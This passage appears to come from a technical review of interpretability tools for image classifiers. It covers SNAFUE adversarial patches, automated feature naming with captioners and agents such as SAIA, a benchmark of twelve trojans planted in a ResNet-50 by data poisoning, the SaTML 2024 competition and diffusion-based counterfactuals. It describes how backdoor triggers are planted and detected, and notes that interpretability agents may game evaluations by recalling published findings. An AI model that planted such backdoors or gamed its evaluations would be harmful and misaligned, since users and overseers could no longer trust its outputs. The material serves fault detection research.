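Results were much worse when the source and target classes were unrelated. Prompted by vehicles' failures to detect pedestrians, the group tried ten kinds of clothing as sources and ten traffic-related classes, such as "fire engine" and "street sign", as targets. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the source images, but only one of the 1,000 selected photographs did, although 54% worked on at least one image.

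The gap between the two kinds of patch has at least two possible explanations. The ranking may have missed photographs that would have worked, or no ordinary photograph may contain enough of the features that the generated patches exaggerate. The second is plausible because a picture of a sweatshirt starts much further from "fire engine" than a picture of an envelope does from "carton". In either case, a failed search is poor evidence that a classifier is safe from such errors. An ImageNet classifier labeling a sweatshirt as a fire engine is also weak evidence that a self-driving car would fail to detect a person.

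### Biases in the data and learned equivalences

Some of the photographs suggest a bias in the training data. Pasting cats into pictures of envelopes made the classifier label them cartons, presumably because people often photograph cats sitting in cardboard boxes. Pasting in young children changed the label "bicycle-built-for-two" to "tricycle". In both cases, the pasted thing often appears with the target object but is not part of it.

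Other photographs share visual features with the target class. Black and white birds made the network more likely to classify images as "killer whale", parallel lines as "spatula", and red or orange cars as "fiddler crab". Birds and killer whales rarely appear together, so Casper and colleagues suggest that the network represents them in the same way.

As with the noodles and the baseball from the activation atlases, more varied training photographs might correct a bias but may do little about a learned equivalence. However, the group sorted the examples into these two kinds by judgement. A researcher could check for a bias by counting cats in the training photographs of cartons and envelopes, and for a learned equivalence by trying the birds on other networks.

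### How the search can fail

Casper and colleagues list five ways in which SNAFUE can fail to produce a useful explanation. The first is that it cannot find a feature that appears in none of the pool's images, and the second is that it may miss a feature that does appear. They tested the second by adding to the pool the exact images that set off four faults they had planted in a network. Only two of the four ended up among the ten selected images.

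In the third kind of failure, the photographs resemble the target class. For attacks meant to make the classifier label a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant, SNAFUE selected pictures of African elephants. The filter removes an image only if the target is among the classifier's top ten predictions, so pictures of a closely related class can remain.

The last two failures affect the interpretation. Sometimes the ten photographs have no visible theme, as in the attack on "damselfly" with "dragonfly" as the target. Other times they have too many themes, as with the photographs that made the classifier label redbones as vizslas.

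The synthetic patches are also often redundant. On 100 random pairs of classes, the group varied the number of patches they trained from 4 to 64 and found little change in the success of the final photographs, although screening more photographs did help. SNAFUE can therefore run faster with fewer patches, but training more may keep rediscovering one of the classifier's weaknesses while missing others. The weighting could make this worse, because it favours whatever the patches have in common. The experiment measured success and not variety, so it does not show how many weaknesses the search misses.

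These problems did not make the method useless. In a later benchmark with planted faults, it was among the tools that helped people most.

### Putting a name to the shared feature

Looking at even ten photographs per pair takes a long time when there are thousands of pairs of classes, so Casper and colleagues tried to automate this step too. They used BLIP, a captioning model, to describe each photograph separately. They then used ChatGPT (version 3.5) to summarise, from the ten captions, what all or most of the images had in common.

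They tried this on five sets of photographs. The summaries were correct for the cats and the children. For the black and white birds the summary was only "birds", and for the red and orange cars it was "vehicles, mainly cars", without the colours that probably mattered. ChatGPT found no common theme for the parallel lines. People were clearly better at the task. Since ChatGPT received only text, it could not recover any colour or pattern that BLIP had left out.

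Better models have removed part of this problem. *ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025) is one system built to describe a whole set of images.

The system uses questions about ten random images at a time to form a guess, such as "the desert is golden yellow", then checks it against every image in the set and keeps it only if it holds for at least 80% of them. On sets of photographs with known captions, the system's average score from a language-model judge was 0.345, compared with 0.302 for the best alternative, which described a single image. The difference was small partly because every image in a set had the same caption.

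To diagnose a classifier, the namer needs a second set of images for comparison, because a description of what one set shares can be too broad. If black and white birds push a picture towards "killer whale" and brown birds do not, the word "bird" leaves out the relevant colours. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, tested this approach on pictures of road users, vehicles and traffic signs. A vision-language model looked at 20 images from each set and proposed ten differences, and repeated this twice with new samples. A second model then scored each proposal by how well it separated the two complete sets.

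With half credit for partial matches, the top-ranked description was right for 56% to 73% of the pairs of sets, depending on where the images came from. Counting the best of the top five descriptions raised this to between 78% and 88%. Writing captions first and comparing them as text worked about as well as showing the model the images. This suggests that a better captioner and a comparison set might have fixed much of what went wrong in the 2022 attempt, and that the two-step design was not its main fault.

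SNAFUE already produces a suitable comparison set. Of the 300 photographs it screens, 290 are similar to the synthetic patches in the classifier's latents but raise the target confidence less than the chosen ten. Whatever distinguishes the ten from the 290 is a good candidate for the feature the classifier responds to. However, Truetsch and colleagues found that accuracy fell quickly once fewer than half of the images showed the difference, so a set with no dominant theme would probably remain unnamed.

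Names based on example images can also be systematically wrong. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, studied features inside the image-processing part of two vision-language models. The usual method shows a model the five images that activate a feature most and asks for a description. They instead gave the model a blank white image, artificially activated the feature, and asked the model to describe the image. For one feature, the example images led to "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while artificially activating the feature led to a description of intertwining branches with berries.

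The group examined the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most. When the example images had heatmaps marking the active region, 125 features that seemed to represent backgrounds were labelled as animals. Hiding everything outside the active region reduced this to about 20. These features were chosen as extreme cases, but the brown dogs and green grass could lead to the same mistake. Combining the example images with artificial activation gave the best scores overall, but this method can't be applied directly to an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which has no language model attached. Hiding parts of the photographs would be easier.

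### Testing the name

A name is a hypothesis that needs testing on new images, and several recent systems do this automatically. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) names single units, including units in the layer of ResNet-18 that SNAFUE uses for its embeddings. A language model proposes a name, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures is the name's score. The language model uses the scores to propose another name, and the process runs for ten rounds. For one unit, early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the final name was "weightlifting".

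For ResNet-18, a generated picture of the chosen concept activated the unit more than a comparison image 97% of the time, compared with 90% for CLIP-Dissect, which picks names from a fixed list. Across all the networks tested, about a quarter of the winning names were not in the starting vocabulary. However, the average correlation between a ResNet-18 unit's activations and how well its name fitted ordinary images was only 0.057. That was better than the other methods, but the names still describe only what activates a unit most strongly and are a poor guide to its behaviour the rest of the time. An attack also depends on many units together, so a list of unit names would not by itself explain it.

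*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) used almost the same method as the work with BLIP and ChatGPT, but with a newer model. It generated 50 images that strongly activated a class, then had GPT-4o mini caption them and write a report on the classifier's biases from the captions. People who knew about the biases in the training data rated the reports at about 4 out of 5, though knowing the biases may have made them generous. Adding the main visual cue named in a report to the image generator's prompt raised the classifier's activation, which is a more convincing result.

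Automated agents also design their own experiments. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called SAIA, built around the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. SAIA can generate and edit images, run them through the classifier and revise its hypothesis. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for images that should score high or low if the conclusion is right. If the two sets of scores are not far enough apart, SAIA starts another round.

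The group tested SAIA on 130 artificial recognition systems, each with a known dependence, such as a bird detector that responds more strongly when the bird is on a beach. For the stronger dependences, a language model judged SAIA's descriptions better than those of simpler methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The group also ran SAIA on two widely used models, and it found that CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

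Ten more systems each depended on two attributes. Five needed both at once, and for these SAIA found both attributes in 80% of cases. For the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only 20% of cases. These figures are rough because there were so few systems. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops looking once it has found one attribute that works. Redundant synthetic patches cause a similar problem for SNAFUE, so giving SNAFUE's photographs to an agent like SAIA would not necessarily uncover a second weakness.

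Most of these systems used small or older language models, and Ferrando and colleagues found that larger ones gave better descriptions, so the published figures probably understate what is now possible. By contrast, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, current tools for reading a network's internal activations have not given agents clear gains, and agents can also work from a model's behaviour alone. For an image classifier, pasting an object into 50 pictures and counting the answers is already a good behavioural test. An agent could use it to run the grey traffic light and square light controls without a person.

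*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns against judging such agents by whether they reproduce published findings, because an agent may remember the original analysis or rely on superficial cues. The finding that adding a baseball can make a classifier label a whale as a shark has been public since 2019, so a language model could report it without examining any images. Testing agents on unpublished faults that researchers have planted themselves avoids this problem.

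## Checking the tool against planted faults

If a researcher pastes a traffic light into a photograph of a bee and the network labels it "fly", the test confirms one association. It does not show which associations the search missed, because nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary network has learned. It is also a poor way to compare tools, since two tools can suggest different objects and both be right. Researchers can measure how often a tool leads people to the right answer only if they use a network with a known fault.

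Researchers can plant a fault, or trojan, in a classifier so that a particular input feature, the trigger, causes a particular wrong answer. Security researchers worry most about triggers that people cannot see, but in their 2023 study, Casper and colleagues planted triggers that anyone could recognise. They then showed people the pictures that each tool produced and asked them to pick out the trigger.

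### Twelve trojans in one network

The group planted twelve trojans in one trained ResNet-50 by data poisoning, which means corrupting a small part of the training data. They fine-tuned the network for two passes through the poisoned ImageNet set. They picked the target classes at random, so the associations make no sense to a person.

| Type of trigger | Images poisoned | Example | Success rate of the example | Range for the four trojans |
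|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1 in 3,000 | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 95.8% | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style | 1 in 3,000 | The texture of elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 100% | 82.0–100% |
| Natural feature | 1 in 1,500 | A fork gives "cicada" | 30.8% | 30.8–42.8% |

For a patch trojan, the group pasted a small picture at a random position in about 430 of the 1.28 million training images (one in 3,000) and changed the label of each to the target class. They blurred the edges of the patch so that the network could not just learn to respond to a sharp border. For a style trojan, they used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the colours and textures of another.

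The natural-feature trojans required no change to the pixels. Casper and colleagues used an object detector to find photographs that already contained a fork, then relabelled them "cicada". They consider these trojans perhaps the most realistic, because any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in much the same way.

Half of the patch and style trojans work only on one source class. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan, but should have no effect on other objects. So that the network would learn this restriction, the training data included, for every poisoned wallet image, one image of another class with a star added and its original label kept.

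The poisoning lowered accuracy on ordinary validation images by 2.9 percentage points, and nobody could identify the faults from that drop alone. But the natural-feature trojans are less well hidden than the others. If forks are as common in the validation set as the poisoning rate suggests, about 33 of its 50,000 photographs contain one, and the network would label about ten of those as cicadas. Someone who looked through all the photographs wrongly labelled "cicada" might notice the forks without any special tool. The benchmark does not include this manual check as a baseline, so it does not show how much the tools add for this type of fault.

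### Saliency maps against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues also tested saliency methods, which are more widely used than adversarial attacks. A saliency method takes one image and marks the pixels that contributed to the classifier's answer. It cannot reveal a trigger unless the researcher already has a picture that contains it. They ran the methods on such pictures, which gave the methods a large advantage.

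An earlier paper, *What Do You See?* (2020), used trojans this way to test seven saliency methods on 36 trojaned ImageNet models, with triggers that varied in colour, shape, texture, position and size. Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods on a ResNet-50 and a VGG19 that had the same patch trojans. Ten of the methods use gradients, while the other six change parts of the input and record how the output responds. Occlusion, for example, covers one region at a time and measures how far the score falls.

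For each of 100 images, the group calculated the correlation between the saliency map and a mask with 1 at every pixel of the patch and 0 elsewhere. A map that marks exactly the patch scores 1, and a map unrelated to the patch scores about 0. The patch covers 8% of the image, so a map that marked a square of the same size but covered only half the patch would score 0.46.

The baseline was an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the classifier. Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat it, though five others did slightly better than the edge detector on average. Even occlusion can miss features that are very small or very large, or that work only in combination.

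The measure penalizes a map that marks only part of the patch, even if the network responds only to that part, such as the eyes and mouth of the smiley. A map that marked a quarter of the patch and nothing else would score 0.48. But the same penalty applies to the edge detector, which has no information about the network, so a method that cannot beat it is probably of little use for finding this kind of fault.

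### Nine tools and a thousand people

The other tools in the study create or select pictures without needing an image that contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues compared nine:

- TABOR, a method from security research, searches for a pattern and a mask that together change the network's answer to the target class. Its developers had used it to recover triggers of a few pixels.
- Four versions of feature visualisation optimise a picture to activate a unit of the network. Two use the target class's output unit, which gives a class impression. The other two use ten units in the penultimate layer that strongly affect that output. In each pair, one version builds the picture from waves (Fourier) and the other uses a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position (CPPN).
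- Adversarial patches are optimised pixel by pixel.
- RFLA-Perturb is the original method for feature-level patches, and RFLA-Gen is the variant that fine-tunes the generator.
- SNAFUE searches for natural photographs to paste.

The researchers recruited 1,000 participants and divided them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one tool, and the tenth saw the output of all nine. For each trojan, participants looked at the tool's ten best pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. The options were pictures for patch and style triggers, and words for natural features. The researchers chose wrong options that were similar to the right one in colour or meaning.

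This table gives the average percentage of correct answers for each type of trigger:

| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner units, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Target unit, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner units, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Target unit, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
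| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Among single tools, the two feature-level methods and SNAFUE had the highest averages, but none reached 50%. If people guessed at random whenever they did not recognise the trigger, RFLA-Perturb's 47% would mean they recognised it 39% of the time.

The three methods' advantage comes entirely from the natural features. They revealed these far more often than any other tool, perhaps because it is easy to get an image of a sandwich from a generator trained on photographs of objects or from a pool of real photographs. For patch triggers, the class impressions made with CPPN did best: 97% of people identified the smiley from them, against 62% for RFLA-Perturb. Class impressions did better here than in the earlier comparison with copy/paste attacks. A smiley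 that makes the classifier label almost any picture a bullfrog may be easier to see in an impression of "bullfrog" than a feature that matters only when a bee is already in the picture.

With CPPN, studying inner units worked less well than studying the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that pictures of individual units include many features unrelated to the trojan.

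Similar methods often failed on different trojans. With RFLA-Perturb's pictures, 98% of people identified the fork, compared with 1% with RFLA-Gen's, but for the strawberry patch RFLA-Gen scored 69% and RFLA-Perturb 10%. At least one tool scored 69% or more on every patch and natural-feature trojan. Yet people who saw all the tools' pictures chose the strawberry only 35% of the time. Casper and colleagues recommend using several tools together, which seems right, but the small gain from 47% to 49% suggests that people also need a way to weed out bad pictures, such as pasting a natural example of each candidate into ordinary photographs.

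No tool recovered the style triggers. This is unsurprising for small patches, because a style trigger changes the texture of the whole image. A region or channel attack might do better, but the benchmark included neither.

### CLIP as a substitute for people

Surveys are slow and expensive, so the group tried having CLIP answer the questions. CLIP turns pictures and text into lists of numbers that a program can compare. The group measured each visualisation's similarity to the eight options and converted the similarities into probabilities with softmax. The average probability for the right option ranged from 6% to 21% across the nine tools, compared with 12% to 47% for people.

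Casper and colleagues concluded that people were still better judges than CLIP, but the two measures are not quite the same. People saw ten pictures at once and could look for a recurring motif, whereas CLIP processed each picture separately. For most tools, the group then averaged CLIP's ten probabilities, so one clear picture among nine poor ones would have little effect on the result. This is evidence against the procedure, but newer models that can compare a whole set of images should be tested separately.

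### The SaTML competition

In September 2023 the group opened the benchmark to other researchers as part of SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Each entry had to supply ten pictures or pieces of text for each of the twelve trojans, and the organisers repeated the survey with 100 people. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* gives the score to beat as 49%, the result from combining all nine tools. In a second challenge, entrants could make one guess at each of four more natural-feature trojans in the network, whose triggers the organisers had kept secret.

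| Entry | Output | Compared with a clean network | Place in the survey | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Generated patches | Yes | 1 | 4 |
| FEUD | Redrawn patches and captions | No | 2 | 3 |
| TextCAVs | Words | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Class impressions | No | 4 | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Natural photographs | No | Not entered | 1 |

MIT CSAIL's results page, *Challenges and Prizes*, lists RFLA-Gen2 as the new record, so its average exceeded 49%. Since RFLA-Gen2 refines RFLA-Gen, feature-level attacks produced both the best single result in the original study and the new record.

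Tuning may explain part of the improvement. The twelve triggers were public, so entrants could see whether their pictures looked right before submitting them. UNIST (2024), the winning team's South Korean university, credits the victory partly to carefully adjusting the method's settings. The secret triggers are a fairer test in this respect, because a person diagnosing an ordinary classifier does not know the answer either and cannot adjust a tool until the right object appears.

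*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting and removing trojans. It gives detailed results for FEUD, which uses a diffusion model to redraw its patches. FEUD averaged 45% across the twelve trojans, below the 47% that RFLA-Perturb reached in the original study. It scored 59% for patches, 63% for natural features and 12.5% for styles, the same as guessing. FEUD came second, so only RFLA-Gen2 improved on the earlier methods.

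FEUD's captions show some of what went wrong. For the wood-grain style, whose target class is a capuchin monkey, the caption was "there are many birds that are sitting on a tree branch", and 5% of people chose wood grain. For the jaguar style, whose target is a vizsla, the caption described a dog in the grass. FEUD includes a penalty for resembling the target class, but in these two cases the patch seems to have picked up the target or its usual surroundings. For the apple trigger, the caption mentioned a blue and green object in someone's hands, and only 3% of people answered correctly. Reese and colleagues point out that FEUD's developers had designed it mainly for patch triggers.

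Prototype Generation, by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, is a form of class impression. It optimises the pixels directly and rewards variety among the pictures. It uses few constraints because a strong preference for natural-looking pictures could hide what the network has learned. Maximising the class score tended to bring out the target's ordinary features and hide the trojan, so the team changed the objective to cosine similarity, which only partly solved the problem. In the competition report, they warn that the method may be hard to use for detecting trojans at scale.

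### Finding triggers with words

TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, produces no pictures. It measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept such as "fork". Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, describe a linear map that converts CLIP's list of numbers for a word into a vector v in the classifier's activation space. The sensitivity of class t to the concept is

v · ∇zₜ

where zₜ is the score for class t and ∇zₜ is its gradient with respect to the activations. At the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, this gradient is simply the list of 2,048 weights for class t. The calculation then needs no images, and a researcher can test a new word almost instantly.

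For example, suppose a network has only three latents and the concept vectors are (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) for "fork" and (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) for "wings". If the trojaned network's weights for "cicada" are (1, 0.8, 0.2), its sensitivity is 0.94 to forks and 1.04 to wings. Wings rank first, as they should for an insect, so the trojan is easy to overlook. Now suppose a clean network has the same concept vectors but weights of (1, −0.1, 0.2). Its sensitivities are 0.13 to forks and 0.95 to wings. Subtracting these from the trojaned network's sensitivities leaves 0.81 for forks and 0.09 for wings, which makes the planted association between forks and "cicada" easy to see.

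For the competition, a language model listed words related to each ImageNet class, and Nicolson ranked them by this difference between the trojaned network and an ordinary pretrained one. RFLA-Gen2 also used a clean network, and these were the only two entries to find all four secret triggers. This suggests that a clean network may help, but five entries and four triggers are too few to separate its effect from other differences between the methods.

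A developer who has fine-tuned a public model still has the original and can make this comparison. But if the fault comes from the original training photographs, another network trained on them would probably share it, and subtracting that network's sensitivities would remove the association the developer needs to find.

### Wrong guesses that may have been right

The secret triggers were a spoon for "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag". These triggers worked only 17.6% to 40.0% of the time, and entrants had no list of options to choose from. Entrants still made 15 correct guesses out of 20, according to the competition report by Casper and colleagues. This is stronger evidence than the survey provided that people can find such faults, at least when they are specialists who know there is a fault to find.

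Hieu Minh Nguyen's entry, which used SNAFUE, was right only about the spoon. Its other guesses included a barrel for "drum" and boxing gloves for "punching bag". A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, so these may be real associations that the network learned from ordinary photographs, and a developer might well want to know about them. The competition counted them as wrong because they were not the planted triggers. A benchmark that checks for only one of a network's many associations with a class will underrate a tool that finds the others.

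The same problem affects the survey. A participant who saw boxing gloves in every picture would have to choose whichever of the eight options looked most like gloves.

### What the scores can support

Forcing people to choose can also make a useless tool look successful. TABOR's pictures were close to random noise, yet 45% of people chose the right answer for the jellybean style and 47% for the strawberry patch. Casper and colleagues suspect that, at least for some of the style trojans, the noise looked more like the right option than like the others. For wood grain, by contrast, several tools scored close to zero, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing. The real level of chance therefore differs from question to question. The organisers could estimate it by giving another group the same questions with pictures made from a clean network.

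Twelve trojans are also too few to rank the better tools with confidence. With 100 participants, the standard error for a single trojan is at most 5 percentage points. But results vary so much between trojans that RFLA-Perturb's 10-point lead over the best class impressions has a standard error of about 10 points, and a different set of twelve could easily have reversed the order.

Casper and colleagues' main reservation is that planting tends to create an unusually strong association, so real faults may be much harder to find. In their results, though, a stronger association did not always make a trigger easier to find. The natural-feature triggers worked least often, but 80% of people identified them with RFLA-Perturb. The style triggers worked up to 100% of the time, and nobody could find them. The comparison is confounded because the natural-feature trojans had twice the poisoning rate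 and their answer options were words. Still, a tool's ability to depict the trigger seems to matter at least as much as how strongly the network responds to it.

Reese and colleagues report a more direct test with language models. Detectors developed for reliable trojans were used to pick out question-answering models with much weaker trojans. The median detector's score fell by less than 0.05 on a common measure where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. This is mildly reassuring, but the task was only to detect whether a model contained a trojan, which is easier than identifying the trigger.

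The competition's organisers defend the benchmark as a basic sanity check. They accept that many real faults are unlike trojans, but argue that a tool meant to reveal unexpected associations should reveal some planted ones. This argument is a good reason to distrust the Fourier visualisations, which did no better than guessing on average. It is a weaker reason to dismiss SNAFUE for guessing boxing gloves, or any patch method for missing a style trojan. Passing the check also does not show how many ordinary faults a tool would find.

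A planted bias is closer to an ordinary fault than an arbitrary trigger is. Nicolson and colleagues planted one in a chest X-ray dataset by removing every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube, so that all the remaining patients with a collapsed lung had one. They trained a ResNet-50 on these images and used TextCAVs to rank 5,000 sentences from medical reports by how strongly they affected the "collapsed lung" score. Of the top 50 sentences, 44 mentioned support devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full data. Even the 13 may reflect a real fault, because patients with a collapsed lung often need such devices and a network can learn that shortcut from unaltered data.

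## Diffusion-generated counterfactual images as an alternative

A network that associates collapsed lungs with tubes may not rely on that association for every patient. To find out what led to its answer for one X-ray, a researcher can make a visual counterfactual, a version of the image with the smallest realistic change that makes the classifier choose a different class. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that starts from a photograph that ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier, labelled "chimpanzee" with 88% confidence. The paper's method, DVCE, altered the animal but kept the overall composition, and ConvNeXt labelled the result "orangutan" with 99% confidence.

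A universal adversarial patch shows something more general than a counterfactual does, namely what someone could add to almost any picture to get a certain answer from the classifier. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) object in *DiG-IN* that pasted patches do not fit the surrounding image, so the result is usually unrealistic. That matters less when the aim is to find an association that holds across many images, and patches have the advantage that researchers can often test the motif by pasting in a real object. A counterfactual is better for explaining a single decision, or for studying features that cannot be cut out and pasted, such as the length of an animal's fur.

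A counterfactual image also does not always reveal a fault in the classifier. If the altered animal really looks like an orangutan, the classifier's new answer is correct. The image is evidence of a fault only if the answer changes while the true class stays the same, for example when only the background was altered.

### Guiding the denoising

DVCE uses a diffusion model that its developers trained on ImageNet without class labels, so the model has no information about which class to draw. The classifier has to supply it. The procedure has six steps:

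1. Add random noise to the photograph, up to step 100 of a 200-step noising process. This hides the details but keeps much of the layout.
2. Use the diffusion model to predict the noise, and subtract it to get an estimate of the clean picture.
3. Run the classifier on this estimate, and use backpropagation to find the change that most increases the log-probability of the target class.
4. Find the change that most increases the distance from the original photograph, measured as the sum of the absolute pixel differences.
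5. Take one denoising step, shifting the result towards the target class and back towards the original.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

The direction of the shift is

g = 0.1 · c − 0.15 · d

where c is the direction from step 3 and d the one from step 4, each scaled to length 1. Without this scaling, a classifier with steep gradients would overwhelm the distance term, and the researcher would have to find new weights for each image. The clean estimate in step 2 matters because most classifiers have never been trained on very noisy pictures.

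### Noisy gradients and a borrowed robust model

This procedure works poorly with a standard classifier. When Augustin and colleagues used it to turn a ladybug into a weevil with a Swin Transformer as the classifier, the target confidence reached 99% but the picture hardly changed, so the result was an ordinary adversarial example despite the diffusion model. A standard classifier's gradient looks noisy because it depends on non-robust features as well as robust ones. Robust models have gradients that are easier to interpret.

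DVCE therefore computes a second gradient from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. If this gradient points more than 30° away from the standard classifier's gradient, the program replaces it with the nearest direction 30° away. A unit vector at 30° has a component of 0.87 along the standard gradient, so a small step in that direction should still raise the standard classifier's target score. The other component, 0.5 at right angles to the standard gradient, brings in changes that people can see. With this correction, the ladybug visibly became a weevil. With a limit of 15° or less, the images often showed no features of the target class.

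The resulting image may then explain the robust model instead of the target classifier. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the two models' gradients over 100 images and 100 denoising steps, and found that it exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases. The correction is therefore active almost all the time, and the paper concludes that the changes cannot be attributed to the target classifier alone. Removing the correction would not help, because *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) found that without it the method produces adversarial examples instead of valid counterfactuals.

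Augustin and colleagues have some evidence to the contrary. When they swapped in two other robust models, the counterfactuals varied little more than when they changed the random noise. But robust models may all have learned similar features, so this is not conclusive. Their test of spurious features is more helpful. A spurious feature predicts a class in the training photographs without being part of what the class means. Counterfactuals for the robust ResNet-50 reproduced spurious features that earlier work had found for "white shark" and "tench", whereas those for ConvNeXt and the Swin Transformer showed them only in some cases. If the robust model alone determined the counterfactuals, these features should have appeared about equally often for all three classifiers. A useful control would be to make a second counterfactual with the robust model alone and trust only the differences between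 the two.

In a survey, 20 machine learning researchers judged that 62.0% of the DVCE images had meaningful features of the target class, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for two other methods. They considered only 34.7% of the DVCE images realistic. The survey used counterfactuals for the robust classifier, which needs no correction, so it provides little evidence of how well DVCE explains a standard classifier.

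### Doing without the robust model

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, avoid the second classifier by restricting where the image can change. Their method, ECED, computes a saliency map for the original class and selects the regions above a threshold. Stable Diffusion redraws those regions from a text description of the target class, and the classifier's gradient then adjusts the latent over several rounds. ECED sets the gradient to zero outside those regions. The masked gradient is less than 90° from the full one, so a small enough descent step still lowers the loss. In one example, ECED turned an Egyptian cat into a Persian cat by giving it longer, fluffier fur.

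ECED removes one outside influence but adds another, which is Stable Diffusion's existing information about what a Persian cat looks like. The fur may therefore come from the text description and not from the classifier. The mask also limits what the method can find. If a classifier relies on a background to recognize the target class, ECED cannot add that background outside the region that mattered for the original class.

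DiG-IN also uses Stable Diffusion, but optimises the starting noise and the numerical form of the text prompt, which can differ at every denoising step. The chosen sampler adds no further randomness, so these inputs determine the finished picture. Backpropagation can then run through the whole process, with any measurement of a classifier as the loss.

To make a counterfactual, DiG-IN finds inputs to the diffusion model that reproduce the photograph. It then replaces the class name in an automatically written caption, so that "a dog at the beach" becomes "a cat at the beach", and raises the classifier's confidence in the target class while penalising changes to the background. The edited caption alone often gives low confidence, so using the classifier does affect the result. But the background penalty has much the same drawback as ECED's mask, since many spurious features are in the background.

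### Comparing classifiers and examining units

The same optimisation can reveal faults in other ways. Given two classifiers f and g and a class y, DiG-IN searches for a realistic image that maximises

f(y) − g(y)

where each term is the probability that the classifier assigns to y. Two of the competition entries compared a trojaned network with a clean one in a similar way.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein compared an ImageNet-trained ConvNeXt with CLIP, which classified images by matching them with class names. The generated images included a waffle that CLIP labelled "waffle iron", a stone bridge that it labelled "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table that it labelled "wooden spoon". The image for "space bar" showed those words against a starry background. CLIP apparently responds to parts of a class name without combining them correctly. The group then found real images of the same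 things in a large web collection, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. This is good evidence that the errors are not limited to generated images, although the group gives no error rates.

Comparing two classifiers can also expose a fault in both. Maximising ConvNeXt's confidence in "goblet" while lowering a vision transformer's produced images of empty wine glasses, which ConvNeXt labelled "goblet" and the transformer labelled "red wine".

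DiG-IN can generate images that maximise or minimise the activation of a single unit. Other researchers had labelled one ResNet-50 unit as a spurious feature for "fiddler crab", and the generated images linked it to sand. Realistic images are easier to interpret than older feature visualisations. However, a diffusion model may add sand, sea and sky together because they usually occur together, so the images alone do not show which one activates the unit.

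### Fidelity, understandability and sufficiency

The usual definition asks for a realistic image with a minimal change. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that this is not enough. Suppose a face is already close to the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". A faint combination of unrelated pixels might change the answer with less total change than moving the mouth, but it would explain less. They propose three criteria, adapted from a 1993 paper on expert systems:

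- Fidelity: the change is plausible, and the classifier responds to it strongly and not through some local irregularity.
- Understandability: only a few features change, so a person can tell what happened.
- Sufficiency: several different counterfactuals for one image reveal the different features that affect the answer.

Their method, SCE, has a mechanism for each. It trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradients to avoid some of the original's irregularities. After every step, it restores the parts of the image that changed little. When it makes another counterfactual, it blocks the changes it has already used. If the first counterfactual removed a bow tie, the second has to change something else, such as a hat.

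SCE is slow because it backpropagates through the diffusion model many times for each image. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiDAE, a method that avoids this. Foundation models are large networks, such as CLIP, that people reuse for many tasks. DiDAE leaves the foundation model unchanged and edits the list of numbers that the model computes for an image. A dictionary supplies directions in which to change these numbers, ideally one for each concept, such as hair colour. DiDAE moves the list along one direction, to the highest or lowest value found in a set of ordinary images, and a diffusion model turns the result back into a picture.

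To explain a classifier, DiDAE first approximates its score with a weighted sum of the foundation model's numbers. For example, suppose a positive score means "freight car", and a photograph of a passenger car scores −1.2. If each unit of movement along a "rail tracks" direction adds 0.4 to the score, the score reaches zero after 3 units. The photograph's current value along that direction is 0.5 and the highest value in ordinary images is 4, so the edit can move the photograph by up to 3.5 units, which raises its score to 0.2 and changes the answer to "freight car". Neither the approximation nor this calculation requires gradients.

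### How the methods score

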